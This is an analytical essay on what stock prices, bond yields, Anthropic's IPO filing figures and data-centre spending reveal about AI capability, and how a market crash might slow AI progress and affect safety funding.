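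Even a technical result with obvious consequences can take time to affect prices. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers in which its models had found attacks on widely used encryption methods, though the attacks are still theoretical. The next day Anthropic's shares fell more than 4%, then finished up 4%, and Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, rose more than 2%. On 3 December, after eight technology companies had called for stronger encryption, Bitcoin fell about 11% and three large cybersecurity companies each gained about 13%, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High*. If the papers caused these moves, investors took three days to react to public information, but if something else caused them, they aren't evidence of how investors judged the papers.

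### Reading expectations from interest rates

Some economists look for expectations about AI in interest rates instead of share prices, which avoids having to guess which companies will profit. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them very rich or to kill them. Someone who expects to be either ten times richer or dead in twenty years has less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

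A standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation, shows how this works:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *m* − ½*γ*²*σ*²

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their spending, *γ* is how strongly they prefer steady spending, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *σ* is their uncertainty about growth. Uncertainty lowers the rate because it leads people to save more.

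Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and uncertainty is negligible. If people expect 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If they expect AI to raise growth to 10%, the rate is 11%. It is also 11% if they expect 2% growth and an 8% chance of extinction every year. A high rate could therefore be evidence that investors expect AI to be powerful, but not of whether they expect it to go well.

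Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and found that long-term real rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth, as the formula predicts. Long-term real rates were low when they first published the argument in January 2023, so they concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the world within about 30 years.

The conclusion assumes that investors had thought seriously about AI. Few probably had in early 2023, and those who had might not have controlled enough money to move the market for government bonds. Inflation, government borrowing and central banks also affect rates. On 1 December 2026 the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.93% to 5.06%, which CNA attributes to oil prices and strong economic reports. With *γ* at 1, AI that added half a percentage point to yearly growth would raise the real rate by only half a point. That extra growth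 would be a large economic achievement, but its effect on rates would be hard to spot among movements like these. Low rates are therefore better evidence against a belief in explosive growth than against a belief that AI works.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by studying American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), they found that long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Yields fell on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and company bonds. Under their model, this means that investors had either lowered their growth forecasts or come to think extreme outcomes (extinction or enormous abundance) were less likely.

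Investors may have found the new models disappointing, or impressive but less dangerous than they had feared. The yields are consistent with either reaction. The sample also contains few releases, and over several weeks inflation figures and central bank decisions can move yields by more than a new model does. Investors often know roughly when a model is coming and what it will do, so some of the reaction may have come before the release date.

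## What do AI companies' revenues and sales claims reveal about capability?

Critics can make a better case from AI companies' accounts than from the stock market, because revenue is what customers have already paid, while share prices and interest rates reflect what investors expect. If an AI system can do a programmer's work, customers should be willing to pay far more than it costs to run, so a developer that can't recover its computing costs perhaps has a system that can't do the work.

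Anthropic's accounts fit that argument well for 2025 but much less well for 2026. In 2025 the company took in nearly $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish its finances before it could list its shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that regulators have not checked it for accuracy. But investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a press release.

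The figures below, in billions of dollars, are from the amended version of 2 November. Most appear in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) or in the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. The net loss for 2025 comes from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

| | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 | July–September 2026 |
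|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.5 | 33.2 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 4.4 | 18.8 | 9.9 |
| Operating loss | 5.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Net loss | 25.1 | 104.0 | 23.3 |

Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss came from investors valuing its shares more highly, so the loss isn't a sign of a poor product. The company had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a $1 million note converts into 100,000 shares. If the shares rise from $10 to $80, the note is worth $8 million, and the company has to record a $7 million loss even though it has paid nobody. Such increases in the value of its notes made up $94.3 billion of Anthropic's loss.

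The operating loss leaves out these revaluations, but it isn't a clean measure of the product either. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented on short contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long ones. It also recorded about $2 billion in charges for its donation programme. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion that quarter.

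### What repeat customers show

A first purchase shows that a customer hopes the product will be useful. A customer who buys more after trying it probably thinks it was worth the price.

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September 2026. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (Indian Express, 2026) explains that customers who had spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending about $900 as a group, including those who had left or cut back. Anthropic's total 12-month revenue rose about 13-fold in the same year, according to *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express, 2026). So for every $100 of revenue a year earlier, Anthropic now received about $1,300, roughly $900 from existing customers and $400 from new ones. Companies define retention differently, so the split is approximate, but most of the growth seems to have come from customers who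 already knew the product.

Most of Anthropic's customers could have stopped paying. Charges based on use brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September, customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue for the previous three months. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst calls the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". The lack of commitments is a risk for shareholders, but it makes the revenue better evidence that customers find Claude useful.

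A company can have a high retention figure even if many of its customers were disappointed and left. If ten customers each spent $10 last year, nine left, and the tenth now spends $900, retention is 900%. Such an extreme case is unlikely at Anthropic, where the number of customers who spent at least $100,000 in a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. But those counts don't show how many smaller customers left.

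Repeat purchases are weak evidence that a product works when buyers can't tell whether it does. Homeopathic remedies, for example, have loyal customers. A programmer can run the code Claude writes and see whether it passes its tests, so a programmer's decision to keep paying is better evidence than a manager's decision to keep buying long-range market forecasts.

Low sales don't show that a system is weak. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 widely but restricts access to Mythos 5.1, which uses the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos could earn much less solely because fewer customers can buy it.

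### Subsidised prices and trial budgets

A customer who pays $1 for work that costs $3 in computing has shown only that the work is worth $1. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's computing costs were 201% of its revenue, so investors were arguably paying for much of the demand. A year later, computing costs, including those for developing new models, were 55% of revenue, so customers as a group now pay for more than the computing they use.

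Some customers probably still get a bargain, especially heavy users on flat subscriptions. But subscriptions brought in only $6.9 billion of the nine-month revenue. Customers who paid by use spent $26.3 billion, about ten times Anthropic's entire revenue in the same months of 2025. Anthropic could also be receiving a hidden subsidy on computing, because some of its suppliers are also its investors and may charge it less than the market price.

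Companies may also buy AI because their directors are curious or afraid of falling behind. This money comes from trial budgets, which companies can cut when they review the results. By June 2026, customers were questioning what they had gained from their spending. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' worry about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

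Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, as customers started examining their bills. That was a sharp slowdown from 144% the quarter before, but if trial budgets had paid for most of their spending, revenue should have fallen.

Anthropic's slowdown may even have come partly from a rival's better AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that people disliked several recent Claude models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic also estimates that its own price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Customers can also leave for reasons unrelated to quality. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

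Some of the revenue is unlikely to last. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% came from customers who were breaking its rules. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) raises a related doubt about revenue from distillation, in which other developers use Claude's answers to train their own models. Investors have reason to give these sales less weight, because Anthropic is trying to stop the practice. The sales are still evidence of capability, since developers would be unlikely to pay to copy a model that didn't work.

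### Sales between linked companies

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 48% of its sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors and suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Most of these sales were to the cloud companies' customers rather than to the cloud companies themselves. A hospital that buys Claude on its Amazon account, for example, pays Amazon, which keeps a fee and passes on the rest. The fee averaged about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The hospital's decision to buy is as informative about Claude's capability as it would be if the hospital had paid Anthropic directly.

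The circular part is the money that cloud companies invest in Anthropic and get back when Anthropic buys their services. Amazon has invested about $18 billion, and Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon. Google has invested about $23 billion and will receive at least $114.5 billion. Suppose Amazon invests $10 billion and Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's computers. Amazon reports $10 billion in sales and Anthropic's revenue doesn't change, although nobody outside the two companies has bought anything.

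Circular financing therefore casts more doubt on the sales of chipmakers and cloud companies than on Anthropic's. It could still affect Anthropic's sales if some of the company's large customers are start-ups that depend on investors' money. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, though no customer provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026.

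Even completely circular sales wouldn't make a model worse. Onwurah objects that Anthropic rents computing from a company that uses Nvidia's chips and has Nvidia as a major investor. This arrangement may inflate Nvidia's profit, but Claude would give the same answers if Nvidia had sold the chips to a company it hadn't invested in.

### Chips that may not last

Critics whom Webb cites in Kiplinger say cloud companies now spread the cost of servers over five or six years instead of three or four. If a company expects $12 billion of servers to last six years but has to replace them after three, it must write off the remaining $6 billion at once.

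The servers would have done the same work in those three years under either schedule. The company might also have replaced them because newer chips were much better, in which case technical progress would have caused the loss. Long schedules are a good reason to distrust reported profits, but they provide little evidence about capability.

### The revenue needed to repay the building boom

The expected life of a chip also affects how much revenue AI needs to bring in. Suppose investors spend *K* on data centres that last *n* years and want a return of *r* a year. After running costs, the data centres must earn this much every year:

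yearly earnings needed = *K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

If investors spend $5 trillion on data centres that last six years and want a 10% annual return, the data centres must earn about $1.15 trillion a year after running costs. If running costs take half of revenue, that requires $2.3 trillion in annual sales, or about $3.2 trillion if the equipment lasts only four years.

Published estimates vary even more, partly because they measure different things. Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth* and The National's *Just how big is $6 trillion?* (2026) give two estimates that Bain made a year apart. A Kiplinger article by the portfolio manager Feroz Ansari (2026) gives The Economist's estimate, and EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) gives one from Columbia Business School. UA.News' *Gartner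 forecasts $4.9 trillion gap in AI investment returns by 2030* reports the research firm Gartner's forecast, and David Cahn gives his own estimate in *AI’s $1.5T Question*.

| Estimate | Revenue needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bain, 2025 | $2 trillion a year by 2030 | Companies spend $500 billion a year on data centres |
| Onwurah | More than $2.5 trillion a year by 2030 | Not given |
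| The Economist | About $3 trillion a year by 2030 | Planned data centres earn a conventional return |
| Columbia Business School | $3.55 trillion a year once the business matures | Covers only US capacity built by 2032, at a cost of nearly $9 trillion |
| Bain, 2026 | $6 trillion a year by 2031 | Companies spend $1.5 trillion a year, a quarter of their revenue |
| Gartner | $8.5 trillion in total by the end of 2030 | Investors want a 12% return on what they spend |
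| Cahn | $1.5 trillion in total, to repay one year's spending | Chips are half the cost, and sellers keep a 50% margin |

Bain estimates that AI companies will need $6 trillion in annual revenue in 2031. It divides the $1.5 trillion they are expected to spend that year by 0.25, the share of revenue that companies can afford to spend on equipment. TechRadar's *Generate $6 trillion in annual revenue or face a major collapse* attributes the 25% to cloud companies' past spending. If AI companies could afford to spend half their revenue on equipment, they would need only $3 trillion.

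Bain's revenue target for AI tripled in a year because expected spending tripled. In 2025, Bain predicted that revenue in 2030 would fall $800 billion short of the target, which implies revenue of about $1.2 trillion. In 2026, it predicted that existing kinds of AI service would bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion in 2031, but the shortfall had grown to more than $4 trillion. The shortfall can therefore grow substantially even if forecasts of AI sales don't fall.

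Goldman Sachs forecasts spending of $765 billion in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion a year. It starts from analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales, then works out how many data centres and how much power the chips would need. Goldman states that this method doesn't try to forecast demand for AI. A revenue target based on such a forecast reflects how much companies plan to build, not what their systems can do.

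Reaching the target would be strong evidence of capability. ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself* breaks down Bain's $6 trillion, which includes $900 billion from robots and other physical uses, $400 billion from self-driving vehicles and other autonomous operations, and $2.7 trillion from new products in fields such as drug discovery. To bring in that much, AI would have to do many things it can't yet do reliably. So a critic can fairly say that anyone who expects the building boom to pay for itself on this scale is also predicting large advances in the technology.

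Missing the target would be much weaker evidence against AI. According to Ansari, The Economist's $3 trillion is nearly 9% of all workers' pay in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI brought in only $1.5 trillion in 2030, investors could lose enormous sums, but customers would still be paying about 45 times what Anthropic received in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue can also fall while AI improves, if prices drop faster than use grows.

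Webb cites a mid-2026 estimate that AI revenue was $25 billion, or 4% of capital spending. Anthropic's revenue alone had passed $33 billion by September, so the estimate was either far too low or left out AI developers' own sales.

### How a boom devalues the seller's word

When investors will pay for almost anything labelled AI, companies with poor products have more reason to describe them as good. Such a claim is useful evidence only if companies with good products are much more likely to make it than companies with poor ones. Suppose that 95% of companies with a working product say it works, and that in quiet times perhaps 20% of companies with a faulty product say the same. Someone who starts with even odds that a product works should, after hearing the claim, raise the probability to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 83%. If 80% of companies with a faulty product make the claim in a boom, it raises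 the probability from 50% to only 54%.

Now suppose half of the products work, and an independent test passes 90% of working products and 10% of faulty ones. A product that passes has a 90% chance of working, whether or not there is a boom. The incentive to exaggerate therefore makes the seller's claims less informative but doesn't weaken the test, as long as the seller can't influence the result.

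Regulators have documented some false claims. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in a January 2025 order that Presto Automation had misled investors about its AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto claimed that the system removed the need for people to take orders, but people had to step in on the vast majority of them. That year, the Federal Trade Commission also accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it had scored only 53% on general text in a test, barely better than chance. Both companies settled.

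These cases show that some sellers misrepresent AI products, but not how often. The regulators had good evidence against the products because they looked at how many orders needed human help and how many texts the detector got right. Those figures would have been damning even if investors had no interest in either company.

Outside tests can also show that a claim is exaggerated even though the progress is real. In December 2024 OpenAI said its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier systems had solved about 2%. Epoch AI, which created the test with funding from OpenAI, tried the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had probably used more computing and a different selection of problems, and the public model wasn't the one it had tested in December. The model customers could use scored well below the announced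 figure, but still about five times as high as earlier systems.

Anthropic also says in its filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, which is hard to judge from outside. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much of the code was routine or how closely people supervised the work. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year. This doesn't confirm that Claude makes its staff more productive, because revenue per employee also rises when customers buy more of an existing product.

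### What each financial fact supports

| Financial fact | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as a year earlier | Many buyers find Claude worth the price | Which tasks it does well, and how many buyers gave up |
| Its computing costs fell from 201% to 55% of revenue | Customers as a group now cover the cost of the computing they use | Whether suppliers undercharge Anthropic |
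| It reported a net loss of $104 billion | Investors raised their valuation of the company | How good its models are |
| Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% | It can't keep growing at its earlier pace | Whether customers want less AI or prefer a rival's |
| Suppliers invest in their own customers | Suppliers' sales may exaggerate outside demand | Whether the systems work |
| Cloud companies depreciate servers over five or six years | Reported profits may be too high | Whether better chips will make the servers obsolete |
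| AI revenue may miss $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year by 2030 | Companies may be building too much | How much AI will improve, and how far its price will fall |
| Sellers profit from exaggeration | Their unsupported claims deserve little weight | Whether a particular claim is true |

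## Would a market crash slow the growth of AI capability?

A crash can delay better AI systems, though it can't make existing ones worse. Developers pay for chips, data centres and researchers partly with money from shareholders and lenders. If that money becomes scarce, developers have to run fewer experiments and train smaller models than planned. Capability would then grow more slowly, even if today's systems did everything their makers claim.

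### Who pays for the chips

Four companies do most of the spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their total planned spending for 2026 at between $720 billion and $740 billion. He expects about $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down.

The table gives the plans from Fitzgerald's count and the results for July to September 2026, in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. Alphabet's quarterly spending figure comes from Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). The other quarterly figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes a Financial Times report.

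| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Spent in the third quarter | Free cash flow in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 35 | −2.1 |

Together the four spent about $207 billion and ended the quarter $26 billion short, so their operations must have brought in about $181 billion. Without outside money, they could still spend roughly that much every quarter, as long as they paid nothing to shareholders and their other businesses held up. That $181 billion is 60% more than the $113 billion they spent in the same quarter of 2025. A crash could therefore halt the growth in their spending much more easily than it could return spending to its level of a year or two ago.

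But the big cloud companies plan to grow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that they could spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations bring in. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet also plans to raise $85 billion by selling new shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

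Share prices affect data centre construction most directly when companies sell shares to fund it. A company raising $85 billion has to issue 425 million shares at $200 each, but 654 million if the price falls 35% to $130. Alphabet's shares had fallen by about that much from their mid-year level by 25 November, according to CNA. The lower price leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company, so they may press the directors to build less.

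### Companies that depend on lenders

Smaller companies have far less cash to fall back on. CoreWeave sold bonds in June 2026 that yielded 9.675%. They yielded 15% by mid-October, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*, and the company's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18% by 25 November. These yields are a good guide to what new lenders would demand, although they don't change what CoreWeave pays on its existing bonds. CoreWeave will need new lenders. Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates* cites a forecast from the research firm CreditSights that the company will use up about $80 billion of cash over three and a half years.

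Expensive debt hurts a chip buyer less than the yields suggest, because chips have to pay for themselves within a few years whatever the interest rate. By the formula in the previous section, $10 billion of equipment that lasts six years must earn about $2.3 billion a year if lenders want 10%, and about $2.9 billion, a quarter more, if they want 18%. For a building that lasts 40 years, the same change in rates would raise the required earnings by about three-quarters. The greater danger for CoreWeave is that lenders refuse to lend at all. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, told Reuters that investors preferred data centres close to completion and wanted more compensation for others (KSL's *Private credit roundup*). If that continues, the shortage of funding will mostly affect capacity that was due to open in 2028 or later.

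OpenAI's position matters most for capability, because it develops leading models and depends heavily on investors. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It has also promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently shrank its latest funding round and lowered the valuation it was asking for. The company said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If most of that is cash, it would cover about three years of cash burn at the 2027 rate, but only a small part of the promised computing purchases.

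OpenAI's revenue stalled in October and November, in large part because customers responded poorly to a new model, GPT-6.2. A disappointing model can therefore reduce the money available for the next one. A shortage of money can also lead to a disappointing model, so when both appear at once, it is hard to tell which came first.

### Delays and cuts so far

Data-centre builders were already having problems before the crash. The blogger Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, while share prices were still near their peak. In August, Nvidia cut a proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). By mid-October, at least 47 large American data-centre projects had stalled,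 lost their backers or failed to get approval that year because of problems with power, permits and money (정, 2026, in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, another summary of a Financial Times report).

The retreats since October mostly have other stated causes than falling share prices:

| Who | What changed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion | Late delivery of data-centre capacity by other companies |
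| OpenAI | Began discussing whether to revise its plans for 2027 capacity | Election wins by candidates who want limits on data centres |
| Banks in Asia | Paused billions of dollars of data-centre loans | New American restrictions on chip exports |
| SB Energy and Firmus Grid, which build for AI | Postponed or shelved their stock-market listings | Nervous investors |

The OpenAI entry comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), and the entry on Asian banks comes from The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*.

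Some of the weakest borrowers have kept their spending plans. On 11 November CoreWeave kept its target of $37 billion to $39 billion of capital spending for 2026 (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026)). Nebius, a similar company, still planned to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027 after its shares had fallen by 53% in a month (IBTimes Australia's *Nebius Stock Plunges 11% Toward 52-Week Low* (2026)). Lenders were also still lending. UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs count of five AI bond sales worth $67 billion between 29 October and early November, and a Bank of America forecast that AI borrowing will rise by 31% in 2027, then fall by 23% in 2028.

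All this is only weak evidence that construction will continue. The big companies announced their plans in late October, before the worst of the fall in share prices, and keeping a plan for 2027 costs them nothing until the bills arrive. Their next quarterly results will be a better test. In the 1840s, railway construction peaked two years after railway shares did.

Money may also not be the tightest limit. Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the American data-centre capacity planned for next year to open on time, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. If a project would have waited a year for electricity anyway, a six-month delay in funding doesn't slow AI down.

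### How much slower would capability grow?

A company's computing power grows as long as it buys more chips than it retires, even if it spends less than the year before. Suppose it buys 100 chips one year, 200 the next and 400 the year after, and retires none, so it owns 700. If it doubles its purchases again, it will own 1,500, but even if it halves them to 200, it will own 900, 29% more than before.

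Researchers usually track the computing used to train leading models. Epoch AI estimated that it grew by 4 to 5 times a year between 2010 and 2024, while the cost of the largest training runs grew by about 2.4 times a year from 2016. Cheaper chips, longer runs and better use of the hardware accounted for the rest. So if training budgets had stayed flat, the computing used in the largest runs might still have roughly doubled each year.

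Developers also find ways to get the same result from less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Epoch researchers and colleagues, examined more than 200 tests of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency multiplies by about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

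Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in effective compute, the amount of computing that would have been needed without the better methods. If computing grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If a crash cut the growth in computing to 1.5-fold a year, which would probably require training budgets to shrink, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold.

That sounds like a collapse, but test scores have tended to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute is multiplied by ten, so the fair comparison uses logarithms:

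slowdown = 1 − ln(4.5)/ln(15) = 1 − 1.50/2.71 = 44%

If the ECI had been rising by 14 points a year, it would now rise by about 8. After two such years, capability would be about 11 months behind its old path, if growth then returned to its old rate.

The calculation assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate when computing grows more slowly. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption. In every row, growth in computing falls from 5 times a year to 1.5 times.

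| Growth in efficiency before the crash | Growth in efficiency after it | Growth in effective compute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 times | 5.3 times | From 26.5 to 8.0 times | 37% |
| 3 times | 3 times | From 15 to 4.5 times | 44% |
| 1.8 times | 1.8 times | From 9 to 2.7 times | 55% |
| 3 times | 2 times | From 15 to 3 times | 59% |
| 3 times | 1.3 times | From 15 to 2 times | 75% |

The lower rows may be more realistic, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Epoch estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments, not for the final training of the models it released. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the efficiency gained since 2012 came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That switch saves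 more computing the larger the model is, so a developer who can't afford larger models gets less out of such a discovery.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) proposes the strongest dependence on computing. It assumes that spending on computing also drives the discovery of better methods, and derives that the time horizon grows in proportion to growth in computing. This is the 75% in the last row. Using OpenAI's own projections of its computing, the model predicts that systems able to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time will arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. A crash would presumably delay them further. The result is based on only six years of data, during which computing and time horizons both grew steadily, so it is weak evidence of what happens when one of them slows.

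There is some evidence that capability can improve without more training compute. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year, yet GPT-5 was more capable. Developers who run short of money can also move chips from serving customers to research, or concentrate on the methods that save the most. A slowdown of between a third and three-quarters seems a fair estimate for as long as the shortage lasts. Capability still grows in every row of the table.

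### Innovation after earlier crashes

The American railroad crash of 1873 is a useful comparison because the builders relied on debt. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, writes that bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the boom, during which the network grew from 35,000 to 70,000 miles in seven years. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a second line to the Pacific but raised only $14 million. He lent the railroad his depositors' money and had to close his bank. Within two years, a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, and work on new lines had almost ceased. Ahamed thinks the crash set the network back by half a decade before investors returned.

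Start-ups suffer most when investors leave. American venture capital investment fell from roughly $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. The economists James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen found in 2009 that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the boom in American research spending in the 1990s. The effect came from young technology companies, which paid for research by selling shares, while older companies' research hardly depended on the stock market.

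The number of projects can fall without slowing progress much. *Crisis Innovation*, by Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti, compared American counties whose banks suffered badly in the Great Depression with counties whose banks suffered less. Independent inventors in the badly hit counties filed far fewer patents. But the average patent improved so much that later inventors cited those counties' patents about as often in total as before, so the ideas lost first seem to have been the weaker ones. Some inventors also moved to established firms, which coped better.

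A crash may remove some of the best projects along with the worst. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups first funded in boom years were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that reached the stock market were worth more and had more influential patents than those funded at other times. Plentiful money apparently lets investors try stranger ideas.

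These studies count patents and companies, and those counts are only loosely related to what a technology can do. Leading AI models also need far more capital than a typical invention, so the railroads may be a better guide to what would happen to the models, while the patent findings may apply better to the ideas behind them. If so, large established companies would take over more of the work after a crash, and researchers would keep developing new methods, but the biggest training runs would be delayed until funding was available. Research cuts in the late 1980s similarly slowed work on AI without stopping progress on neural networks.

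### What a crash would do to AI safety work

If AI capability grew more slowly, AI safety researchers would have more time to work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, but a crash could also take away their funding.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, considered this question in a 2024 essay, *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*. He expected a crash to delay advanced AI modestly by making it harder for developers to raise capital. He also pointed out that many donors to AI safety hold wealth that rises and falls with technology shares, so they would have less to give just as the public was deciding that the warnings had been a false alarm.

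The Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave away more than $100 million in 2022, some of it for AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November, and researchers who had planned around the fund's grants had to look for money elsewhere. Safety funding now depends partly on the value of AI companies themselves. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of it will probably go to safety research. A gift of a million Anthropic shares was worth about $74 million at the low on 25 November and $121 million eight days later.

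A crash would leave safety researchers better off overall if it slowed capability growth by a larger percentage than it cut their budget. Suppose some dangerous ability is three years away and safety research receives $100 million a year, or $300 million before the ability arrives. If capability growth slows by 44%, the ability is 5.4 years away, and a yearly budget of $56 million would still provide about $300 million in total. Researchers would be worse off only if their budget fell by more than 44%. Some work, such as passing laws, benefits more from time than from money. Extra years are less help to work that can't begin until the dangerous systems exist.

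The change in public opinion may matter more than the budget. A government that took the crash as proof that AI doesn't work might stop preparing for AI, which is the first mistake in Pellon's table. It would be stopping in the years when preparation had become easiest.

### Do bubbles leave something useful behind?

Some people welcome bubbles because investors' losses pay for things that everyone else keeps using. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, makes the most careful case for this view. Companies typically earn 10 to 15% a year on their research and development, but the return to the whole economy is 40 to 85% in the studies he cites, because other firms copy and build on the results. A company that considers only its own profit will therefore turn down research that would benefit society.

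Suppose a research project costs $100 million and will earn the company $80 million, but will be worth $300 million to society as a whole. A sensible investor refuses to fund it. An investor in a mania believes it will earn $200 million and pays for it. The investor loses $20 million, but society as a whole gains $200 million. Morck argues that manias can thus partly make up for a lasting shortage of research. He thinks countries whose stock markets allow manias may have grown richer as a result.

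During bubbles, companies increase their research spending by more than their other investment, and the innovations of the 1920s and 1990s booms were unusually important. The crash of 1929 ruined investors in electric power, but the power grids stayed in use. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies kept only 3.7% of the value of new ideas in the United States between 1948 and 2001. If AI follows that pattern, it could lose investors a lot of money and still benefit society enormously.

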